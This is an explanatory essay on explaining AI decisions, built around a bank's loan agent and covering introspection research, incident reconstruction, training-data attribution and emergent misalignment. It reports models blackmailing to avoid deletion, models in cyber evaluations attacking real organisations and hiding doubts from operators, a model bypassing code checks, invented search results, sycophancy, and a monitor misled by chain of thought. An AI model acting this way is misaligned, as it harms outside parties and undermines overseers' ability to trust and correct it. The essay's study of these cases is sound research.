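A model's stated reasoning can mislead by hiding a bad motive or by suggesting one that had little to do with the act. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on investigating alarming behaviour by AI models, discusses experiments in which models threatened to blackmail people to avoid deletion. Some models wrote about preserving themselves, but Macar and colleagues found that those sentences had a negligible effect on how often the blackmail happened. When Hopman and colleagues removed an instruction telling the model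 to consider what its situation implied for its ability to keep pursuing its goals, Claude Opus 4.1's blackmail rate fell from 86% to 18%.

### What models know about themselves

Models may still have some knowledge of their own workings. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues trained models to predict facts about their own answers, such as the second character of what they would write. They then tested whether a second model, trained on the first one's behaviour, could predict those facts as well. Llama 3 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a generally stronger model, predicted Llama correctly only 31.8% of the time. Llama seems to have had some information about itself that another model couldn't learn from its behaviour. This advantage disappeared on more complicated tasks.

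Plunkett and colleagues (2025) studied a case closer to the bank's problem. They trained GPT-4o to choose between things such as flats or loans using a randomly chosen weight for each attribute, without telling it the weights. When they asked the model how much each attribute mattered to it, its answers matched the real weights moderately well. Training it to report the weights accurately also improved its reports about other choices.

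Jack Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether a model can detect a change to its activations. Lindsey added the pattern for a concept to Claude's activations and asked whether it noticed an unusual thought. Claude Opus 4.1, the best of the models he tested, detected and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time, and almost never reported an unusual thought when he had added nothing.

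In another of his experiments, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually answered that the word was an accident. But when he also added the pattern for "bread" to its activations from before the word appeared, the model was more likely to say it had intended the word and to make up a reason for it. The first result is evidence of self-knowledge, because the model was apparently checking an internal trace of its earlier intention. The second shows that this check can be fooled, and that the model then readily makes up a reason.

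These abilities exist but are inconsistent, and a 20% success rate on a carefully chosen question is far too low to justify accepting a model's account of a refusal without checking it.

### People misreport their reasons too

The trick with "bread" resembles an experiment on people. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed participants pairs of photographs of faces, asked which face they found more attractive, then handed them the chosen photograph and asked them to explain their choice. Sometimes the experimenters used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph. Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed a swap, they explained why they had preferred the face they had turned down, sometimes mentioning features that only that face had, such as earrings. The researchers called this choice blindness.

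*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) concluded that people often explain their behaviour with common theories of why anyone would do such a thing, rather than by observing their own minds. Claude's account of carrying the 1 fits this description well. In one of the paper's studies, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked, nearly everyone denied that it had influenced them. People's accounts of what had influenced them also often resembled the guesses of outsiders who had only read about the situation.

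It would be odd to reject every explanation a model gives because some are rationalisations, when we accept explanations from loan officers who may also be rationalising. Studies of both people and models also concentrate on situations that researchers designed to hide the real influence, so they don't show how often explanations of ordinary decisions are wrong.

A model's stated reasons still need to be checked, just as a loan officer's do when much depends on them. A tribunal looks at the file, compares similar cases and questions witnesses. A bank can do all this with an AI agent, and can also rerun the same case a hundred times with one fact changed, which nobody can do with a loan officer. An untested explanation is therefore harder to defend when it comes from an agent than when it comes from a person. A mistake can also affect more people, because every copy of a model may share the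 same blind spot, while a loan officer's affects only that officer's customers.

### A wrong explanation of a real incident

In July 2026 Anthropic was in the same position as a bank that had accepted its agent's reasons. It had been testing Claude models with cybersecurity exercises in which a model has to find a secret piece of data belonging to a fictional company. The testers told the models that they had no internet access, but a set-up error had left the models connected. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that several models got into the systems of real organisations.

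In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software on a public site. Systems belonging to 15 outside parties installed it, and the model then entered a security company's live database. In its chain of thought, it repeatedly described all of this as a simulation. Anthropic first said that the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the exercise. This explanation made the incidents look more like failures of set-up than of the models.

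In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation in a much longer assessment, which also added a fourth incident. It admitted that it should not have drawn firm conclusions about the models' beliefs only from their statements. It now said the models had shown biased reasoning (interpreting evidence in whatever way let them carry on) and recklessness (continuing to try to finish the task even when this could do harm).

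The incidents wouldn't have happened without the set-up error, but the error doesn't explain what the models did with the connection. In a separate test, testers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately switched on internet access. Mythos 5 still took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

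The September assessment used four kinds of evidence: the chains of thought, the models' answers to questions inserted partway through a replayed run, readings of their activations, and replays in which the researchers had edited something. Only the first two depend on what a model says about itself. Anthropic trusted those two most because researchers have more experience interpreting them, but the edited replays did the most to discredit the July account.

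### Did the model believe it was in a simulation?

Mythos 5 probably did not simply misread the evidence, since fresh copies of the model read most of it differently. The researchers showed the copies, one at a time, the responses that the model had received from the systems it was dealing with. The copies judged 79% of these responses to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly identified such signs in about 1% of its actions. It had attributed them to the simulation in 72% and ignored the question of whether the system was real in the remaining 27%.

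Some of this gap is to be expected, because the fresh copies had a direct question to answer and hadn't spent hours in an exercise that its designers had described as offline. A sensible person told the same thing would also have leaned towards "simulation" at first. But such a person would presumably have begun to doubt it at some point, whereas Mythos 5 became less likely to say that its actions might affect real systems. The researchers paused the run at many points to ask about this. Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to its plan, it said they might in up to 88% of its answers. A couple of hundred actions later, this had dropped to around 15%, although the evidence was still growing.

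To test whether the stated belief was driving the model's actions, which the evidence above does not settle, the researchers edited the record at particular points and let the models continue from there many times.

| Model | What the researchers changed | Result without the change | Result with the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Added clues that the systems were real | Acted outside the exercise in about 45% of replays | About 45% |
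| Mythos 5 | Added a line stating outright that the system was live on the public internet | As above | Never continued with the original plan, but looked for a simulated alternative in 22% |
| Internal research model | Replaced a real company's name with an invented one | Backed off in 5.5% | 0% |
| Internal research model | Began its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real | As above | 100% |
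| Opus 4.7 | Added a record showing that the target was an established business | Acted on the target in 69% | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a notice that access was not permitted | As above | 23%, almost all of it only reading |

The first row is the strongest evidence against the July explanation. With the added clues, when Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, it wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%. But it went ahead just as often. In one replay it noted that it was looking at either the real thing or a very complete simulation, and carried on. Since the belief that the target was simulated could weaken this much without affecting the action, it can't have been the main thing that made the action possible. The second row shows that the belief still had some effect, because the model gave up its plan when the evidence left no doubt that the target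 was real. A fairer semantic explanation would be that Mythos 5 was set on finishing the exercise, assumed without checking that its surroundings were simulated, and would have carried on even if it had thought they were probably real.

The model seems to have kept going partly because it had already started. When the researchers inserted a reminder to stay within the systems named in the task, the model stopped 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time if it had taken three more turns since then.

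Opus 4.7 behaved in much the same way, but for a different reason. It had come across a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one, and it wrote in its chain of thought that the company's website was real, but it assumed that the site was part of the exercise. More proof that the company was real therefore didn't change its behavior, but a sign that it lacked permission changed it a lot. Its belief that it had permission was shallow. When the researchers asked whether it had permission, it said yes in 75% of its answers, but when they asked who had given the permission, it always conceded that nobody had.

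A true explanation of one run can still give a false impression. The internal research model, which Anthropic had not released, stopped in one run because it recognised the name of a real company. With an invented name in its place, the model never stopped, which supports this explanation. But the model stopped in only 5.5% of replays with the real name, each up to ten actions long, so the explanation doesn't show that it reliably stops when it encounters a real company. If each further stretch of ten actions had carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would have had about a 43% chance of stopping within a hundred actions. If instead whatever kept it going in one stretch also applied in the next, it might never have stopped. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

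### Was it hiding something?

Anthropic found no attempt by the models to conceal evidence of their actions, no coordination with other agents, and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. This counts against the more alarming explanation that the models knew what they were doing and tried to conceal it, or had some aim of their own. The finding is fairly strong because it rests mainly on the record of what the models did rather than on the reasons they gave. One replay also supports it. The researchers gave the internal research model a permitted way to abandon the exercise if its environment had failed. From the point where it lost contact with its original target, the model used that option within four turns every time, which is hard to reconcile with a wish to break into systems for its own sake.

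A common way to tell deliberate wrongdoing from error is to look for a cover-up. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* applies this method to Kimi K2 Thinking, a model that sometimes bypassed a check on its code instead of fixing the faults the check had found. It did this less often when there were fewer faults, which suggests that it was avoiding the work. The researchers then let the model choose how much of its work a reviewer would see, and it was no more likely to choose a narrow review after cheating. They found no substantial evidence that it knew the developer would disapprove, but they warn that it might have recognised the test or not understood it.

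The evidence on whether Mythos 5 hides doubts is more worrying than the evidence on whether it hides actions. It admitted possible harm in 13% of its answers to an ordinary question, but in 27% when the researchers described the answer as a private note that the operators wouldn't read. When it had admitted some risk and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it stopped or cut back only 7% of the time and withdrew the admission 56% of the time. When it withdrew an admission, it contradicted its earlier answer, so at least one of the two answers can't have been an honest report.

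The researchers also used the natural language autoencoders from the previous section to turn the model's activations into sentences. Of the 234 actions where the model referred to a simulation, 44 had a description suggesting that the surroundings were real, although nothing in the nearby text suggested this. Some descriptions of its later answers referred to the model building a justification for continuing. But the descriptions can contain invented details, and a model that writes an argument for continuing is building a justification whether or not it believes the argument. Anthropic calls this evidence weak and says it found no sign that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading.

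So it is still unclear whether Mythos 5 sincerely believed it was in a simulation or only supposed it, as someone might adopt a working assumption to make a job easier. Anthropic's own researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief at all. The recommendation to an operator is much the same either way, because the replays show that the model would go ahead despite a serious chance of real harm.

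### What a reconstruction needs

Most incidents are smaller than these and get less attention. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes cases with minimal real-world impact and sorts them into four categories of action, such as submitting a sensitive form on a real website and working around a restriction to reach data behind a fee. A model that submits a form might have taken the site for a mock-up, misread its instructions, or known it shouldn't submit the form and done so anyway. The submitted form would look the same in each case.

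Innocent explanations for a model's behavior are often hard to guess. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* collects ten cases, including one in which testers planted defamatory material about Anthropic and Claude Opus 4.5 invented search results to replace it. This looked like deception to protect the company. On closer study, the model seemed to have mistaken the material for an attempt to manipulate it, which it had been trained to ignore.

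To choose between such explanations, an investigator first needs a complete log of the instructions, everything the system read, every action and response, its chain of thought, and the exact version of the model. The essay also lists copies of the files as they were at the time. If the decorator's credit file has been updated since her refusal, a replay with the current file tests a different decision. Nobody can restore websites and other live services to their earlier state, so investigators may have to use another language model to imitate their responses.

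A complete log can still fail to show why a system acted. In *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)*, Ozturk and Aydiner (2026) distinguish the integrity of a record from the truth of what it describes, and evidence that supports an answer from evidence that the model relied on. For example, the agent's note on the decorator might cite her bank statements, and the statements might support the note, even though the agent made its decision before opening them. Ozturk and Aydiner cite a 2025 study by Wallat and colleagues in which up to 57% of the citations in some systems were unfaithful in this way.

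To find out what the model relied on, the decision has to be rerun with one thing changed. *A Berkeley View of Systems Challenges for AI* (Stoica, Song and colleagues, 2017) proposed building systems that could record and faithfully replay the computations behind a decision, then repeat them with altered inputs to find which ones had caused it. Language models complicate this because the same input can lead to different outputs. In a 2025 experiment that Ozturk and Aydiner cite, 1,000 runs of one prompt produced 80 different texts, even at the setting meant to remove randomness. A single replay therefore proves little. Suppose the bank replays the decorator's application 100 times and the agent refuses it 70 times. In another 100 replays, with later end dates on her contracts, the agent refuses it 20 times. The contracts clearly matter, but to be honest in its letter, the bank would also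 have to tell her that it might have approved her application as it stood.

The investigator also needs a source other than the model's own words. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, METR listed what outside investigators would need. The Decoder reports that the list includes complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and the ability to run the models to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations.

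Anthropic's tests of its monitoring system show how relying on one source can fail. The system, itself a language model, read records of the incidents to see whether it would have raised an alarm. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the chain of thought led it to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed the chain of thought, it flagged about half. In the internal research model's case, however, the monitor caught the incident only because the model had written about the harm it was causing, and it flagged nothing when given the actions alone. An investigator would do well to read the log twice, first without the model's stated reasons and then with them.

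## How did training make the system decide this way?

Suppose the bank has replayed the decorator's application often enough to be sure that her missed payments led to the refusal. It tells her that the model treated them as a sign that she wouldn't repay, and she asks why. The log of her application doesn't contain the reason, because the model already treated missed payments this way before she applied.

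She needs a training-history explanation. It covers the learning phase, which *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes from the operating phase, when the trained model handles real cases. Beaudouin and colleagues think most people don't need the details of the learning procedure, which is largely trial and error on a huge scale. But the goal that developers set for it and the quality of the data matter a great deal.

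In *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, Sheh and Monteath (2018) complained that explainable AI researchers had largely overlooked the learning phase. They imagined a military system that mistakes a turtle for a weapon. The people in charge would want to know both which parts of the picture the system reacted to and how training led to the mistake, since this could help them work out where else the system will make it and how to fix it.

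### One loan model, two possible histories

The bank trained its model on records from several lenders. One possibility is that borrowers who had missed payments before applying really did default more often than others, and the model learned this.

In the other history, earlier missed payments predicted almost nothing, but one lender had miscoded its records. Whenever a borrower defaulted, the lender's software copied the payments missed on that loan into the column for payments missed before the application. Nearly everyone who defaulted with this lender therefore seemed to have missed payments before applying, and the model learned to predict default from earlier missed payments.

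If both histories end with the same weights, the Shapley values, activations and replay results for the decorator's application are identical. It is also true in both cases, as the semantic explanation says, that the model refused her application because it treated her missed payments as a sign that she wouldn't repay, but it had good reason to do so in only one of the histories.

They also call for different remedies. In the first history, the decorator can become a better risk by paying on time, and the bank may have no reason to change anything. In the second, the bank should correct the records, retrain the model and review everyone it refused because of missed payments. Waiting to see who defaults would reveal the fault only slowly, because the people the bank refused never get a loan to repay.

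A developer who doesn't know how training produced a behavior can only patch the results. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of DALL-E 2, an image generator that drew mostly white men when people asked for a "CEO". OpenAI had the system quietly add words like "Black" or "female" to people's requests. This made the pictures more varied but left the bias in the model.

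### Which records taught the model this?

One way to investigate the learning phase is training-data attribution, which scores each training example by how much it contributed to a particular output. The obvious method is to delete one record, train the model again and see what changes. With a million records, that would take a million training runs. An influence function estimates the result without retraining:

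I(z, z′) = ∇L(θ, z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(θ, z)

Here z is a training record, z′ is the case we want to explain, θ is the model's weights after training, and L is the model's error on an example. The gradient ∇L lists how quickly the error changes as each weight changes. The Hessian H is a table of how those rates change as the weights change.

The rightmost term, the record's slopes, shows which way the record pushed the weights. H⁻¹ turns that push into an estimate of how far the weights would move if the record were missing. The slopes for z′ then show how much this movement would change the model's error on the case. Dividing by the number of records gives the estimated effect of deleting one. To explain a refusal, we treat "refuse" as the correct answer, so a positive score means the record pushed the model towards refusing.

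For example, a model might have a single weight, its estimate of the default rate among people with missed payments. If three out of four such borrowers defaulted, training with squared error sets the weight to 75%. The formula predicts that deleting one defaulter would lower it to 68.75%, while retraining without that borrower gives two out of three, or 66.7%. With 300 defaulters among 400 borrowers, the prediction is wrong by about two parts in a million.

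The formula is harder to apply to neural networks. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) lists several problems. The formula assumes that training has reached the bottom of a bowl-shaped valley in the error, but developers usually stop before that, and the error surface often isn't bowl-shaped. The standard repairs make the formula usable but change what it estimates. The Hessian of a large model is also too big to compute, so researchers approximate it or leave it out. Even the exact effect of deleting one example can be misleading, because it depends on chance events in training and can miss the combined effect of a group of examples. Deleting any one of the miscoded loan records would change almost nothing, although together they caused the model to penalise missed payments.

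Sindlinger and colleagues tested the method on language models small enough to train repeatedly. They chose a pattern a model could learn, such as "the boy hurt himself" being grammatical and "the boy hurt herself" not. They trained one model on a full collection of text and another on the same collection without the sentences their filters identified as showing the pattern. If only the first model got a test sentence right, it had probably learned the pattern from the removed sentences. They then counted how many of the ten most influential sentences came from the removed set.

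In the largest models, the best results ranged from 86% for sentences like "there are few cars" to 30% for "himself" and "herself". For facts, such as which country Warsaw is the capital of, the best results were 35% with one collection of text and 26% with another. An ordinary keyword search found the "himself" sentences every time, but it did worse than the best influence method on facts and on two of the other three grammatical patterns.

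Some of the misses may be real influences; "The boy hurt his knee", for example, could well help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". But for facts in the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top sentences mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris but not France. For two of the grammatical patterns, the method worked well only when the researchers looked for sentences that favoured the right version over the wrong one. The bank should likewise ask which records made the model refuse the decorator *rather than* approve her.

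It is safer to treat a high influence score as a lead than as an explanation. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), Dai, Zhou and colleagues tested such leads by removing the most influential sentences for 15 grammatical patterns and retraining their models. Accuracy fell further than when they removed the same number of sentences at random, so the scores had identified sentences that had a real effect. This check took about 5,700 hours of graphics processor time.

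Influence scores can also measure different things. Biderman and colleagues point out that some methods estimate an example's average effect if developers reshuffled the data and trained again, while others estimate its effect on one existing model. These estimates can differ because examples seen late in training tend to matter more. The decorator's refusal came from one existing model, but a bank deciding whether to buy a lender's records again would care more about the average effect.

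A small credit model takes minutes to train, so the bank can leave out each lender's records in turn and retrain, instead of relying on estimates. If missed payments stop affecting the model's decisions without one lender's records, the bank knows to inspect those records.

### Training again with one thing changed

Researchers have used this kind of controlled retraining to study emergent misalignment, in which training a language model on a narrow bad habit makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by giving GPT-4o further training, called fine-tuning, on 6,000 examples of insecure code. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), models trained this way start praising dictators and recommending crimes when asked questions unrelated to code.

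When Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course, the broad misbehaviour largely disappeared, so the code alone can't explain it.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found the same effect with bad advice. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of several fields, such as health and car maintenance, along with correct and incorrect answers. Models trained on the incorrect answers became broadly misaligned. One trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. Models trained on correct answers in the same fields did not become misaligned, so the subject matter wasn't responsible. In mixed datasets, mild misalignment appeared once 25% of the health answers or 75% of the code examples were bad.

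The researchers compared the model's internal features before and after this narrow training to find out why its effects spread. One feature that became more active normally responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Amplifying this "toxic persona" feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave better. The researchers suggest that GPT-4o had learned to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text. Bad advice is more likely to come from an unpleasant character, so training the model to give bad advice strengthened its imitation of that character, including the character's other habits.

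Later work supports parts of this account. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that keeping a similar set of patterns out of a model's activations during fine-tuning prevented the broad misalignment, and that adding them to a model without this fine-tuning produced it. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for the origin of such features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

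*Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training-data attribution could find the link between the insecure code and the misbehaviour. The study compared the gradients for 6,000 insecure and 6,000 matching secure pieces of code with those for the misaligned model's harmful answers. A randomly chosen insecure example resembled the harmful answers more closely than a randomly chosen secure one 86.5% of the time in a Mistral model, but only 60.4% of the time in a Qwen model. Chance would give 50%, so the link was detectable in both models but weak in the Qwen model.

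The same training can also affect models very differently. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. They scored the change in behaviour from 0 (no change) to 1 (the worst possible behaviour). The averages ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to size. The fine-tuning method may have left much of the Qwen model untouched. Insecure code produced an average score of zero on eight questions from the original study, although discriminatory answers became more common. The researchers ran each combination only once, and they regard the explanation as unsettled. Besides the persona account, some theories focus on the intent that the data implies and others on the training process itself.

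"It was trained on insecure code" explains a model's behaviour only when combined with facts about the model and how the training worked. Reversing the misalignment with more training can also mislead. Wang and colleagues found that about 120 examples of secure code were enough to almost eliminate the misalignment they measured. But in *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues trained misaligned models on up to 10,000 examples of good behaviour, and the models passed the usual tests but still sometimes misbehaved when a prompt resembled the insecure code. A developer relying on those tests would have thought the old training no longer mattered.

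### What the developers chose

Experiments can reveal what a set of records did to a model, but not why anyone included it. In 2018, Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas argued that people can understand a model's rule perfectly well and still find that it makes no sense to them. To explain why the rule is what it is, they wanted developers to document the choices behind the model. (Guidance on explaining AI decisions sometimes calls this a process-based explanation.)

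For example, somebody at the decorator's bank decided how late a payment has to be to count as missed, how many years of history to use, and what counts as a default. If an old missed payment still counts against her because a developer kept six years of history when two would have predicted default equally well, a dated note about the decision would reveal that, but inspecting the weights would not.

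Documents are better evidence of what developers intended than of what happened. In the history with the faulty software, the bank's documents would still describe the column as payments missed before the application, because everyone believed that was what it recorded. An auditor can check such a description against the original records.

### How well do developers explain unwanted traits?

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update that made GPT-4o noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) attributes the problem to several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened the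 main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI's explanation is plausible, and the company openly called it an early assessment, but hardly tested it. Going back to the earlier version restored more balanced answers, which is good evidence that something in the update was responsible. To find out which change it was, OpenAI would have had to retrain the model without the ratings reward, then without each of the other changes, and it doesn't report doing so.

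OpenAI investigated a sillier habit more thoroughly. After the launch of GPT-5.1, its models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces this to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality. Nerdy responses were 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as other responses.

The instructions for the Nerdy personality asked for playful language, so they could have caused some of the mentions of creatures on their own. OpenAI compared answers to the same tasks with and without creatures, and found that those with creatures tended to get a higher reward for being Nerdy in 76.2% of the datasets. As training went on, mentions also increased by nearly the same proportion in answers written without the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI concluded that the habit had spread from the Nerdy setting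 to the rest, probably helped by the reuse of the model's own answers as training data.

That is good evidence, but OpenAI doesn't report retraining a model with only the suspect reward removed. It both removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data, so a later decline in goblin mentions wouldn't show which change had worked.

Independent experiments show that a habit can spread like this, but doesn't always. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, trained models to mention goblins, giving each model a different standing instruction. The habit spread widely to other instructions when the model was trained with "You are a helpful assistant", but with some other training instructions it mostly stayed confined to the one used in training. Across four habits and 15 instructions, habits tended to spread less when the training instruction made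 the model's activations less like its usual ones. OpenAI's explanation would be stronger if the company had shown that the Nerdy instructions were the kind that let habits spread.

*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the kind of test that is missing. Its researchers studied how a preference, such as one between elephants and tigers, can pass from a judge to a model through the judge's scores. They had two judges score every answer and split the reward into two parts:

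r = c + αs

Here c is the average of the two scores, s is half the difference between them, and α controls how much of the difference is kept. With α = 1, the result is exactly the first judge's score. With α = 0, the model still learned the required format but no longer picked up the preference in either case tested. The removed part made up only a few per cent of the variation in the reward. In another test, a preference passed to the model under one wording of the judge's instructions but not under two others that meant the same thing, so "the judge preferred tigers" would have been too general an explanation.

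### Are training histories just stories told afterwards?

Anyone who searches enough training data can find a possible origin for almost any behaviour. If a model started mentioning lighthouses, for example, they could point to the many lighthouses in its training text. An explanation based on training history therefore deserves some suspicion if it only fits behaviour that has already been observed.

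Some histories also predict what will happen when the training changes. Biderman and colleagues compare this to a prediction Darwin made in 1862. He had seen an orchid with a nectar tube almost 30 centimetres long, and he concluded that a moth with a tongue to match must exist. Others found the moth more than four decades later.

There are a few results of this kind for training. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, although the model still scored zero on their misalignment test. The score rose with more bad data. Before training the model, Zhao and colleagues measured how unusual each instruction made its activations. They then trained a model to respond to a playful instruction more as it normally would. Habits the model later learned under that instruction spread more widely, as their theory predicted.

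Reddy and colleagues tested a prediction on a larger scale. They took a collection of nearly 940,000 examples that developers use to fine-tune models and removed the 20% whose effect on the weights was most like that of unsafe answers. Many of these examples looked harmless. Models trained on the rest were harder to trick into unsafe answers, and the success rate of one automated attack fell by up to 22%. Removing examples that another language model judged unsafe helped less. The result supports the claim that the removed examples had weakened the models' safety, but it doesn't support any particular explanation of why.

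Biderman and colleagues caution that someone could predict a property by fitting a curve to past training runs, or find a recipe that works by trying many, without understanding the property or the recipe. A correct prediction rules out many bad explanations but can leave several good ones.

Many training histories will also remain untested because nobody can afford to repeat the original training of a large model. Researchers can test a smaller model instead, but results varied enough in Domingues and colleagues' experiments to make this risky. Developers can still publish an explanation, as long as they say which parts they have tested.

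### "It was rewarded for this"

The most common training-history explanation, that the model was rewarded for the behaviour, adds nothing if the only evidence for the reward is the behaviour itself. For example, a developer who sees a model flattering people and concludes that flattery must have been rewarded has only restated that the model flatters people.

Explaining a behaviour by the reward that trained it is informative when someone can identify that reward without inferring it from the behaviour. OpenAI did this in the goblin case by comparing scores for answers to the same task. Its explanation of sycophancy is weaker in this respect, because OpenAI says that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers but doesn't report how much higher the new reward scored them.

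Even a well-documented reward may not explain why a model learned one behaviour rather than another that would have earned just as much. Suppose the bank's agent received a reward whenever its decision matched an experienced loan officer's. It could have earned this reward by learning to judge whether people can repay, or by learning that the officer disliked lending to decorators. To find out which it learned, the bank would have to test the agent on applications where the two would lead to different decisions.

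Training sometimes produces behaviour that nobody rewarded. Wang and colleagues also trained models by rewarding wrong answers in a single field, such as car maintenance. Many of these models became misaligned on unrelated questions that played no part in the reward. The reward explains the bad car advice, but to explain the wider misalignment, we need an account of what the models had already learned and how the new training drew on it.

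A reward also differs from a goal. A reward changes a model's weights during training, whereas a goal, in the sense used here, has to influence the decision itself. An agent that earned rewards for clearing applications quickly might now be trying to empty the queue, or it might only have learned to skip long documents. To say that the agent refused the decorator *in order to* save time, the bank needs evidence from how it handled her application as well as from its training. The bank could, for instance, replay the application with an empty queue and see whether the agent reads her contracts more carefully.

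## Do explanations help the people who check AI systems?

Suppose the bank has a loan officer review its agent's refusals before they go out. She sees the agent's reasons for each refusal and can overturn it. The bank hopes the reasons will help her catch wrong refusals.

Explanations can affect the people who check an AI system in three ways that are easy to confuse. Checkers may like the explanations, which researchers measure by asking how clear or convincing they are. They may understand the system better, which researchers often test by asking them to predict its outputs. Or they may catch more of its errors, so that more of the final decisions are right. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) similarly separates an explanation's plausibility to people from its utility, meaning whether it helps them achieve a goal, and treats faithfulness as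 a further property.

An explanation can improve people's ratings, understanding or decisions without improving all three. Martens and colleagues (2025) used a language model to turn SHAP values into short stories. People found the stories more convincing than the values alone in 93% of cases and usually understood the model's reasoning much better, but they didn't agree with its decisions any more or less often. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that people gave the worst ratings to the design that helped their decisions most. In a small study, *The Role of Individual User Differences in Interpretable and Explainable Machine Learning* (Gleaves, Schwartz and Broniatowski, 2020), people familiar with machine learning felt better supported by the systems they tried but didn't necessarily gain real insights.

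There is some good evidence that explanations can improve understanding. In *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (Yang, Folke and Shafto, 2022), participants guessed which of two labels an image classifier had given to each of 89 pictures. The classifier had mislabelled 59 of them, but people who saw only the pictures expected it to be right 73% of the time. The researchers theorise that people assume an AI will decide as they would. Heatmaps of the pixels that influenced the classifier made people's guesses about 14 percentage points more accurate when it was wrong, and slightly less accurate when it was right. However, participants could see what was in the pictures, whereas the loan officer can't see whether the decorator will repay.

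### Are people and AI better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and the two did together. To compare results across different tasks, the paper uses Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by how much individual scores vary.

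People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). When the AI was better than people, adding people made its results worse (g = −0.54). When people were better, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). In one set of experiments, an AI was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. People judged 55% of the reviews correctly alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. They identified 81% of the birds correctly alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

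Explanations made no significant difference to any of this. The result is disappointing, but it doesn't prove that explanations are useless. The analysis compares experiments that differ in many other ways. It also pools all kinds of explanation, so the average could be close to zero if some helped and others did harm. The experiments also predate the fluent explanations that recent language models write.

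### How a fluent reason hides an error

An AI's explanations can make people more confident without making them more accurate. In the first of three experiments in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 27 people tried to work out the missing panel in visual puzzles. They were right 37.0% of the time alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer, and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation, which was either a written reason or a heatmap. Their confidence barely changed when they saw the answer, but rose when they saw the explanation.

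To find out whether an explanation helps people catch errors, we need to separate the cases where the AI is right from those where it is wrong:

accuracy = p × A + (1 − p) × R

Here p is the share of the AI's answers that are right, A is how often people accept those right answers, and R is how often they replace a wrong answer with the right one. Cohen and colleagues measured A and R in two further experiments. One used visual puzzles with 100 people, and the other used logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, with 80 people. They chose the questions so that the AI was right 60% of the time.

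| Task | What people saw besides the AI's answer | Accepted right answers (A) | Corrected wrong answers (R) | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Reasons written by the AI | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Puzzles | Probability of each answer | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| LSAT | Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| LSAT | Reasons written by the AI | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| LSAT | Reasons written by experts | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
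| LSAT | Probability of each answer | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

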